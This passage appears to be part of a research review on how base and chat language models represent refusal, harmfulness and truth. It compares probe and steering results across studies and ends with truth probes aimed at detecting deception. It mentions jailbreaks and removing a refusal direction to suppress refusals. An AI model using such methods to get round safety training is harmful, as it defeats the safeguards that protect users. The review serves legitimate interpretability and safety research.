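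The closest earlier study is *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), which found that probes trained on base models sometimes work on the corresponding chat models. These probes predict the answers to questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, rather than whether a request is harmful.

Shrivastava and Holtzman gave a base model a neutral sentence, such as "This document describes" followed by an occupation. They fitted a linear regression on the model's activations to predict the number it gave when asked directly. They then applied the regression to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers, which they extracted with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

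For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It often did worse for political figures and invented names, though probes trained on the chat model often did poorly on these too. The reported correlations come from the best layer in each case, so they look somewhat better than they would with a layer chosen in advance.

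Unlike Tsatsos, they also compared their probes with behavior. They asked the chat models which of two occupations ranked higher on an attribute, and built a ranking from thousands of such answers. For IQ and the share of women in an occupation, the larger Gemma model's ranking correlated above 0.7 with the predictions of a probe trained on that model. They take this as a sign that the model uses the information, but they didn't steer or ablate anything, so the evidence is only correlational.

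## Refusal in models that have had no safety training

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. A direction associated with refusal in chat models also separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base models they were trained from. It is less clear how much of this comes from ordinary text and how much from chatbot replies in the pretraining data.

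### The chat model's direction in the base model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 chat models depends on one direction in each model's activations. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations reduces refusal, and adding it makes a chat model refuse even harmless requests.

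Arditi and colleagues checked in an appendix whether the refusal direction exists before post-training. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They added a newline after each instruction, recorded the activation there, and computed its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in the chat models, and the base models showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that post-training repurposes a representation that the base model already has.

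The result shows that a base model separates the two kinds of prompt along this direction, but not that it refuses anything, because the researchers read the activations before the model generated any text. A base model could instead use the direction to predict text. Knowing that a question about building a bomb concerns a dangerous subject helps predict what follows, whether the text is a thriller, a news report or a forum thread that a moderator is about to close. Arditi and colleagues say that base models do not refuse harmful requests, and that a base model given a question is likely to continue with another question.

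The separation may also partly reflect differences in wording. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar datasets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone almost perfectly separates AdvBench from Alpaca. The appendix has no text-only baseline, so a direction that tracked the style of these datasets could have produced the same pattern in both models.

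### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse requests. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and harmless requests from Alpaca. The models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The table shows average refusal rates for these models and their chat versions.

| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
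|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48 | 3 |
| Chat models | 90 | 3 |

To get answers from a base model, the experimenters had to format the prompt as a conversation. Qwen's chat template worked for its base model. With Gemma's chat template, the base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they changed the template slightly and labelled the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA 1, they used plain user and assistant labels. They left out the introduction normally given to its chat version, Vicuna, because its description of a helpful and polite assistant might have influenced the base model's answers.

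The experimenters counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals phrased differently, which base models probably write more often than chat models do. It could also count an answer that begins with an apology but then gives what was requested, so they read through the answers to check.

The gap between the 48% and 3% refusal rates is more informative than the 48% itself, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. If the conversation format alone had triggered the refusals, the base models would have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. They must have responded to some difference between the two sets of requests, although that difference could again include wording.

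The experimenters also computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. When they added each chat model's direction to its base model's activations, at the layer the direction came from, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests and began refusing harmless ones. So the base models must already have some way of turning this direction into a refusal. A base model's direction does not always work in the chat model, though. For example, LLaMA 1's direction did not control refusal in Vicuna the way Vicuna's own direction did.

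In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested other base models on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Without changing the weights, they then searched each model for a small set of neurons that would produce refusals by itself while the rest of the model complied. In every model they found a set, containing less than 1% of the neurons searched, that produced refusals to every BeaverTails request, although the search had used a different dataset. The base models' refusals also depended much more on these neurons than on random sets of the same size.

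Yu and colleagues conclude that base models contain weak refusal circuits. The refusals' dependence on these neurons is good evidence that the neurons contribute to them. The 100% figure is weaker evidence, because the search rewarded refusal and could have produced it by combining neurons that normally do other things. A set of neurons that made the model refuse every request, harmful or not, would also score 100%. When the researchers repeated the search on a single checkpoint from Llama-3-8B's safety training, the sets they found had an average overlap of only 26%. They take this to mean that the model implements refusal in several redundant ways, but the overlap could also be low because the search can produce refusal from many different sets of neurons.

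### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its replies online. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later, so their pretraining text may include chatbot refusals, and many of the refusals these models write read like a chat model's.

Developers include some of this text deliberately. Qwen's developers report that they mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, as they had for earlier Qwen models, and used Qwen models to write part of the training text. That would explain why Qwen's base model could follow a chat template. Such a model has had no post-training, but it has learned from more than ordinary web pages, so its refusals are weak evidence of what a model would learn from those pages alone.

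Filtering is another possible cause. Gemma 2's developers removed unsafe text from its pretraining data, and if few harmful answers remain, a refusal becomes a more likely continuation of a harmful request. But filtering alone is unlikely to be enough. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained only on the safest pages answered slightly more harmful requests than the model pretrained on unfiltered text.

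LLaMA 1 is the best check on contamination among the three models, because its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralizing ones. When the experimenters added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, the model often declined harmless requests by replying that it didn't understand them or couldn't help, which they called "incompetent refusals". People often write online that they can't help because they don't know how, so a model could easily learn this kind of reply without any chatbot text in its training data.

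The refusal direction also worked less well in LLaMA 1. Adding it produced more refusals in all three models, but removing it reduced refusals only in Qwen and Gemma. Results from one old model aren't enough to determine why. Chatbot text in the pretraining data may give a base model a refusal mechanism closer to a chat model's. LLaMA 1 may also just be a weaker model, since it sometimes only repeated the instruction, or its refusals may depend on more than one direction.

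Another objection, raised by readers of the results, was that the prompts named one of the speakers "assistant". A base model predicts what the characters in a text would say, and assistants in ordinary writing decline to help with crimes. One commenter said a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". On this view, the refusals are predictions about a character and don't require the model to have a general tendency to refuse.

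A small follow-up supports the idea that the prompt matters. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the speaker labels. With Vicuna's introduction added, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. There is no figure for harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the introduction made Pythia more cautious about harm or made it decline everything. A direct test of the objection would run the same requests with several different labels for the second speaker and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

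In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the few weights that contributed most to harmful answers, set them to zero, and measured how often models refused or expressed caution before and after. They tested several base models, as well as OLMo-3-7B at six stages of training, the first three in pretraining and the last three in post-training.

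| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 19 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, base | 23 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 48 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 40 | 96 |
| OLMo-3-7B, main pretraining | 33 | 8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, midtraining | 45 | 13 |
| OLMo-3-7B, long-context training | 50 | 58 |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 46 | 96 |
| OLMo-3-7B, DPO | 79 | 99 |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 87 | 99 |

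These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Orgad and colleagues combined each request with a jailbreak and counted warnings as well as outright refusals. For example, they would count a response in which a base model writes "this is illegal" and then carries on.

The change in refusal rate after removing the harmful-answer weights is more useful than the starting rate. Qwen2.5-14B and the midtrained OLMo model started at similar rates, 48% and 45%. After the removal, Qwen mostly refused, as post-trained models did, while OLMo hardly ever did. Orgad and colleagues infer that Qwen's pretraining data contains examples relevant to alignment. In OLMo, removing the weights lowered the refusal rate before the long-context stage and raised it by 8 points after that stage, before any post-training. That rise disappeared when they allowed a larger loss of general ability.

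A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned about refusing. Model rankings also vary between studies. Llama-3-8B had the highest refusal rate of the three models Yu and colleagues tested, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest in Orgad and colleagues' table.

### Harmfulness or refusal?

If a base model has a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and adding it produces refusals, that direction could represent either that the request is harmful or that the next thing to write is a refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these in chat models by reading the activations at two positions. A chat template puts a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark the start of the model's reply. They read harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request, and refusal at the last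 token of the template, just before the reply begins.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template, each as a difference in means between the same harmful and harmless prompts. Because only the position differs, calling the second direction "refusal" depends on evidence that chat models represent different things at the two positions.

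Zhao and colleagues found that evidence in the chat models' mistakes. They computed one average activation for harmful requests that a model had refused and another for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the harmful requests it had wrongly accepted, and which was closer to the harmless ones it had wrongly refused. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, so accepted harmful requests were closer to the average for refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, they mostly grouped by whether the model had refused, so the same requests were closer to the average for accepted harmless ones. This reversal occurred in all three chat models.

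The two directions also differ. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, which is small but well above the roughly 0.016 typical of two random directions in its 4,096-dimensional space. Chua and colleagues measured cosines between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and then fell through the later layers.

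Across five families of chat models, Chua and colleagues found that the directions separate most clearly in Llama and Gemma, and they describe Mistral and Qwen as more entangled. That description is hard to reconcile with the low cosines they report for most of Qwen's layers, so the choice of layer may matter as much as the model family.

If adding a direction to a base model's activations makes it refuse, that direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues made the chat version of Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests by adding the harmfulness direction, and 100% by adding the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction also caused refusals in the other two models, but was much less effective. A base model that has learned that assistants refuse harmful requests would also refuse if steering made it represent a request as more harmful.

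The cosines in Arditi and colleagues' appendix could reflect either refusal or harmfulness, for a similar reason. The researchers took the direction from a chat model's template tokens, which suggests refusal. But they read the base models' activations without a template, at a newline directly after the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness.

Harmful and harmless prompts can be separated along the refusal direction even if it has a low cosine with the harmfulness direction. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations at the end of an instruction are 20 units apart, and the line between them has a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction. The averages are then 20 × 0.1 = 2 units apart along the refusal direction. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, the AUC is 0.92. A base model with only a harmfulness direction could therefore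 separate the prompts well along the chat model's refusal direction.

Several results suggest that base models represent something like harm, though none is conclusive. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argues that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, because simple classifiers distinguished malicious from normal inputs with nearly 100% accuracy in early layers. But Wang and colleagues later obtained similar accuracy from probes that had mostly learned phrasing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models linearly separate all five moral categories it examined, and that post-training selectively changes this structure but does not create it. However, it required only an AUC above 0.55, which is a low threshold, and it tested moral language in general, not requests.

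Features of a base model can also express most of a chat model's refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes rebuilding the refusal direction of a Gemma chat model from features learned on its base model. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original direction, compared with 0.98 for features further trained on chat data. Squaring these values gives the share of the original direction's squared length that each set of features captured, about 74% and 96%.

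The remainder may reflect something that post-training adds. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base and a chat model by learning one shared set of features for both. Some of the features specific to the chat model relate to refusal. One is active after the model declines a request, which fits the idea that refusal comes from post-training. But others respond to harmful instructions or to unethical content about race and gender, so pretraining does not seem to supply all of the harmfulness signal.

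The training method also affects how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse, using three methods on each: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference optimization. The reasoning-based method produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. A base model's geometry therefore can't fully determine how its chat version will refuse.

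Most plausibly, base models have a partial harmfulness signal, and those exposed to chatbot text also learn to connect it to refusals. Nobody has yet shown that a base model has a separate refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models and suggest tracking the harmfulness signal through training as future work.

Base models would suit that test because they often accept harmful requests. A model that refuses about half of them would provide many examples of both refusal and acceptance. Researchers could match the two groups of requests for severity and wording, then compare the model's activations at the end of the instruction and at the end of the template. If the groups differed only at the end of the template, the model would probably have a refusal signal of its own. If they already differed at the end of the instruction, the model might simply be refusing the requests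 it recognizes as harmful.

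## Truth and refusal compared before and after post-training

Du and colleagues looked for two directions in the same models, one for whether a statement is true and one for refusal, and tested whether each still works after post-training. The truth direction worked almost unchanged, while the refusal direction mostly failed, although one result doesn't fit this pattern.

Du and colleagues mainly studied three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's chat model, and a version that other researchers had made by supervised fine-tuning alone on Tulu 3, a public collection of example conversations. Different developers trained the chat model and the fine-tuned version from the same base model on different data, so the fine-tuned version is not an intermediate stage of the chat model. They repeated the truth experiments on Mistral-7B and the refusal experiments on Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

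### Truth: the base direction still works

The truth experiments used six sets of simple statements, such as "The otter is a mammal" (true) and "Platinum has the symbol La" (false). Du and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones at layer 12 of Llama's 32. They trained each probe on five of the sets and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning one topic's vocabulary.

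The truth directions of the three Llama versions had high cosine similarities. The probes also transferred well, as the accuracies show (in percent):

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
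| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

On the chat model, the base model's probe was on average 0.6 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. On the fine-tuned model, the base model's probe did better than the fine-tuned model's own on five of the six sets. On Mistral's chat model, the base probe did between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than the chat model's own.

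The base probe was also more accurate on the chat model than on the base model for four of the six sets, with a large gain on cities. Post-training therefore seems to have moved true and false statements further apart along a direction that the base model already had. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests showed a similar but smaller effect.

Du and colleagues left out the fine-tuned version of Mistral because its performance was no better than guessing. If they mean the probes were at chance, then fine-tuning did not preserve the truth direction in this case, and the model should be included in the count.

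For steering, they needed the base model to answer in the same format as the others, so they put four labelled examples before each test statement. One was "The city of Dar es Salaam is in Tanzania. This statement is: TRUE". Two of the examples were true and two were false. They then added the truth direction in layers 8 to 12 to make the model call a false statement true, and subtracted it to do the reverse. With D as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is:

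effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

If steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. An effect of 1 would mean complete confidence in the wrong answer. In the chat model, the base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, and the chat model's own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88. On the same set, the two directions' effects never differed by more than 0.04. The differences were even smaller in the fine-tuned Llama and in Mistral's chat model.

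It is less certain that the direction represents truth. Du and colleagues say in the main text that they also included the four examples when computing the direction, but in an appendix they say they used the statements alone. After four labelled examples, a model predicts "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the next word, so a direction computed there could partly represent that word. The steering test can't rule this out because it measures only the one-word answer.

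### Refusal: the base direction fails in the chat models

Du and colleagues found the refusal directions using 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, formatted as conversations. They computed a difference in means at every layer and token position, then kept the direction that changed refusal most. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the fine-tuned and chat models.

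They then added the directions while the models answered 100 harmless prompts, and counted replies that began with a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Refusals without steering (%) | With its own direction (%) | With the base model's direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama, chat | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen, chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma, chat | 2 | 75 | 9 |

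Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction has "limited forward transferability". This is true of the three chat models but not of the fine-tuned one, where the base direction caused more refusals than it did in the base model. With 100 prompts per test, a gap between 85% and 8% is too large to be due to chance.

They suggest that the fine-tuned model is especially prone to refuse, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the chat model. DPO can change refusal a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained six copies of one model and compared how much refusal varied between copies with how much it varied between random seeds. DPO raised the ratio of the first to the second from 3.3 to 16.4.

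But adding the *fine-tuned* model's direction made the chat model refuse 98% of the harmless prompts, so it can still be pushed toward refusal, though not with the base direction. The DPO explanation also requires the fine-tuned model to be an earlier stage of the chat model. Different developers fine-tuned the two models, so the difference could equally come from their fine-tuning data. A better test would add the same base direction to every checkpoint of a model such as OLMo 2, whose developers released one after each stage of post-training.

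A simpler explanation for the low cosine similarity may be that the two directions came from different token positions. In Llama, Du and colleagues took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the chat direction from the last. The base prompt ended with a newline, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so its fourth-last token was probably the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Du and colleagues may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction, and those two have low cosine similarity even within one model.

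Position can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen and Gemma both directions came from the last token and the same layer, and the base direction still did much worse than the native one. Length might also matter, because Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so a base direction could fail because it was too short rather than because it pointed the wrong way. Rescaling both directions to the same length would test this.

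### Reading harm and producing a refusal

The base model's refusal direction failed to drive refusal, but this is compatible with the evidence that base models separate harmful from harmless prompts, even along a chat model's refusal direction. A direction can separate the two kinds of prompts without controlling whether the model refuses.

Suppose a chat model has two coordinates, one for how harmful a request is and one for whether to refuse, and that it refuses when the second is above 1. Harmful prompts average (2, 2) and harmless prompts average (0, 0). If the base model has learned only the first coordinate, its direction from harmless to harmful prompts is (2, 0). A probe along that direction separates the chat model's harmful and harmless prompts well, but adding the direction to a harmless prompt gives (2, 0), so the model still answers. Adding the chat model's own direction, (2,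 2), makes it refuse.

Recognition of harm and refusal are less cleanly separated in real models, because later layers can turn one into the other. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when they steered along the harmfulness direction. They also found that deleting the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate of Llama 2's chat model from 100% to 85%. Some of its refusal therefore depends on tokens that mean little to a base model.

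Du and colleagues chose refusal directions for their effect on the output. This makes a mismatch more likely, because a direction that is good at changing the output may not be the one that best separates the inputs.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Gemma chat model with questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two with an AUC of 1. But adding the difference-in-means direction for "invented" made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

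Galeone and colleagues also measured the cosine between a detection direction and a refusal direction. It was 0.12 both before and after instruction tuning, which they take as a sign that pretraining creates the gap between the two. This is weak evidence because they built both directions from the model's output vectors for chosen words, so the unchanged cosine mainly shows that tuning barely changed those vectors.

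They also found that these cosines did not predict which behaviors they could steer. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a refusal direction will fail, and the steering results in Du and colleagues' table are much better evidence. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

How well a concept separates in a model's activations is still related to how well it can be steered. Bhattarai and Alhanai found this link across concepts, and it can also hold across the layers of one model. Nguyen and colleagues steered a version of Gemma-2-9B toward refusal at layers where harmful and harmless prompts were far apart, and harmful answers fell by 19 percentage points. Steering at the layers that had the largest causal effect on refusal in a separate test reduced harmful answers by only about 5 points.

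This explanation of Du and colleagues' result therefore still needs testing. They measured probe accuracy and steering for truth, but only steering and cosine similarity for refusal. A test would use the base model's refusal direction as a probe on the chat model, with harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording. If the direction separates the prompts well but steering with it still causes few refusals, the explanation is probably right. If it separates them badly, post-training has changed how the model represents the requests along that direction.

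### Negated statements: a model can represent the answer and get it wrong

Laubrock (2026) measured this gap directly for truth in *Represented but misread*. He gave six base models and their post-trained versions 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each statement was true or false. He compared linear probes at the last token of the prompt with the models' preference for "True" over "False".

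The probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The models' answers were often much worse. Laubrock reports separation in standard deviations, which corresponds to these AUCs:

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
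| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The base version of Apertus favored "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones, although a probe could read the right answer from its activations. Post-training corrected this pattern in its answers. The Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two answer words.

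Post-training appears to have changed how the models represent statements as well as how they use those representations. Laubrock ran a base model and replaced its activations at certain tokens with those of the post-trained version. From about the middle of the network onward, replacing the activations at tokens after the statement was enough to correct the answers. In earlier layers, the activations at the statement's own tokens mattered too. In OLMo 2, replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 achieved 82% of the improvement. In the other three models he traced, doing this at the best layer achieved between 19% and 45%.

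Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even though a probe at the end of the prompt scored almost perfectly throughout. A probe trained on plain statements also ranked false negated statements above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but ranked them correctly after fine-tuning. The description "represented but misread" fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

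How well a probe transfers also depends on where in the input it reads the activations. In another task, Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes trained on activations from the text itself transferred between base and post-trained models with an average loss of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation. Probes trained at the last token of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the network. This might explain part of the contrast between truth and refusal. Du and colleagues say they took the truth direction from the end of the statement, but took the chat models' refusal directions from the last token before the reply, where post-training changes the activations more.

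Laubrock also showed that a small amount of training can determine whether a model uses a distinction correctly. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 examples that labeled a news article as written by a person or an AI. With correct labels, the AUC of the model's answers on new articles rose above 0.99, compared with 0.54 when the labels were random.

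On short chat messages, however, the correctly trained model fell to 0.34, well below chance. Features that mark AI writing in news often mark human writing in chats. A probe fitted to the chat messages still reached about 0.82, against 0.84 in the base model, so the two kinds of writing were still separable, but training on news had taught the model to label them backwards. Word-frequency classifiers did at least as well as the probes on this task, so the distinction may be mostly one of style. Even so, good separation in a base model did not ensure that further training would improve its answers.

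### The training method changes the refusal direction

For each of their base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B), Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 66% of 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised with jailbreaks. The rate was 34% after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after fine-tuning with reasoning, and 1% after ORPO. These three versions also refused 60%, 43% and 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts, respectively. All three came from the same base model, so how well that model separated harmful requests can't explain the differences between them.

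In every model family, the refusal direction after each post-training method differed from the base model's and from the directions after the other methods. The directions after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. The choice of prompts doesn't explain these differences well. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from random subsets of the prompts, the cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.9, except in some early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, where it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8.

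The parts of the network that matter for refusal also changed. Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time. In the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. With reasoning, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) near the end of the network, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several feed-forward blocks.

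These results suggest another reason why Du and colleagues' base direction worked in one Llama model but not the other. Different post-training can give the same base model different refusal directions, so whether the base model's direction transfers may depend on the post-training.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, while the other two methods shared 20,000. The difference in prompts can't explain why training with reasoning produces a distinct refusal direction, since it used the same prompts as ordinary fine-tuning. More likely, the direction differs because the Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write out their reasoning before they answer. Their refusals therefore don't need to be determined by the end of the prompt, which is where researchers usually extract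 a refusal direction. But the Llama model trained with reasoning often refused direct requests without any visible reasoning, and its refusal direction was also distinct.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the same random seed for all their training runs. Repeating each method with several seeds would show how much the refusal direction changes when only the seed differs.

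## Deceptive statements: from detecting falsehood to detecting intent

Du and colleagues found that a base model's truth direction works almost unchanged in the chat model. That doesn't yet help with detecting deception, because their test statements had no speaker who could be lying. Researchers trying to detect lies also started with true and false sentences, often using base models. More recently, they have trained probes on instructions to be honest or dishonest. The studies of this kind described below all used chat models.

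### True and false sentences

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple sentences from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and recorded the activation at the full stop. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false sentences on one topic formed visibly separate groups when plotted along their directions of greatest variation.

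The separation also carried over between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words, a result that shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain.

Probes that seem to detect truth might instead detect likelihood, since a language model learns to predict likely text and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, where false sentences tend to be more likely than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model predicts "France". The correlation between a sentence's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their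 negations. The models must therefore represent something about truth beyond likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark also steered the models to treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, a difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two had similar classification accuracy. However, the difference-in-means direction from the likelihood data scored 0.70, so the steering result is less specific to truth than the probing result. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such simple statements.

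### Why negation reverses a probe

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two earlier kinds of truth probe failed to generalize in very basic ways. They tested the probes on LLaMA 30b, a base model, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. One probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

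Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the models do have a general truth direction, but that affirmative sentences alone can't isolate it. They approximate the activation for a sentence as:

activation ≈ topic average + t·G + t·p·P

Here t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction. P is a second direction that points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

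Suppose G = (1, 0), P = (0, 2) and the topic average is (0, 0). The difference in means for affirmative sentences is then (2, 4), which points in the same direction as (1, 2).

| Sentence | t | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
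| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction ranks the two affirmative sentences correctly but reverses the two negated ones. When G and P are perpendicular, a negated sentence scores t(|G|² − |P|²) along this direction, so the true and false negated sentences are reversed if P is longer than G and tie if the two are equally long. Training on all four sentences solves this because the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), which makes the difference in means point along G.

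In the example, the second coordinate is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan. P may therefore represent whether the two places belong together, which is close to an explanation Marks and Tegmark suggested. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, perpendicular to it further on, and the same in later layers. We would expect this if the model first represents association and then computes truth.

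Bürger and colleagues ran their main experiments on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where G separated true from false sentences of both kinds with an AUC of 0.98. G also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or". They found a similar pair of directions in the base version. They don't claim that two directions are enough for every kind of sentence, but their account is a good answer to the negation objection. It also fits Laubrock's finding that probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards in two base models and correctly after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have caused that change by lengthening G relative to P.

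### When truth becomes separable in pretraining

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that next-token prediction could produce a truth direction because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of whether the text so far has been true.

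They tested this on small transformers with artificial facts. Each training example stated two facts, and with probability ρ both were correct. Otherwise, both had random answers. With many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reading lowers the model's loss on the second answer by:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether an example is true is 1 bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer network learned to separate true from false examples. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

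Ravfogel and colleagues also varied ρ, the share of true examples. This is the closest counterpart for truth to Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text. Raising the share delayed the separation, which still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true but not when all of them were. We can't tell from the delay whether more false text also leaves truth more clearly represented by the end of training, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

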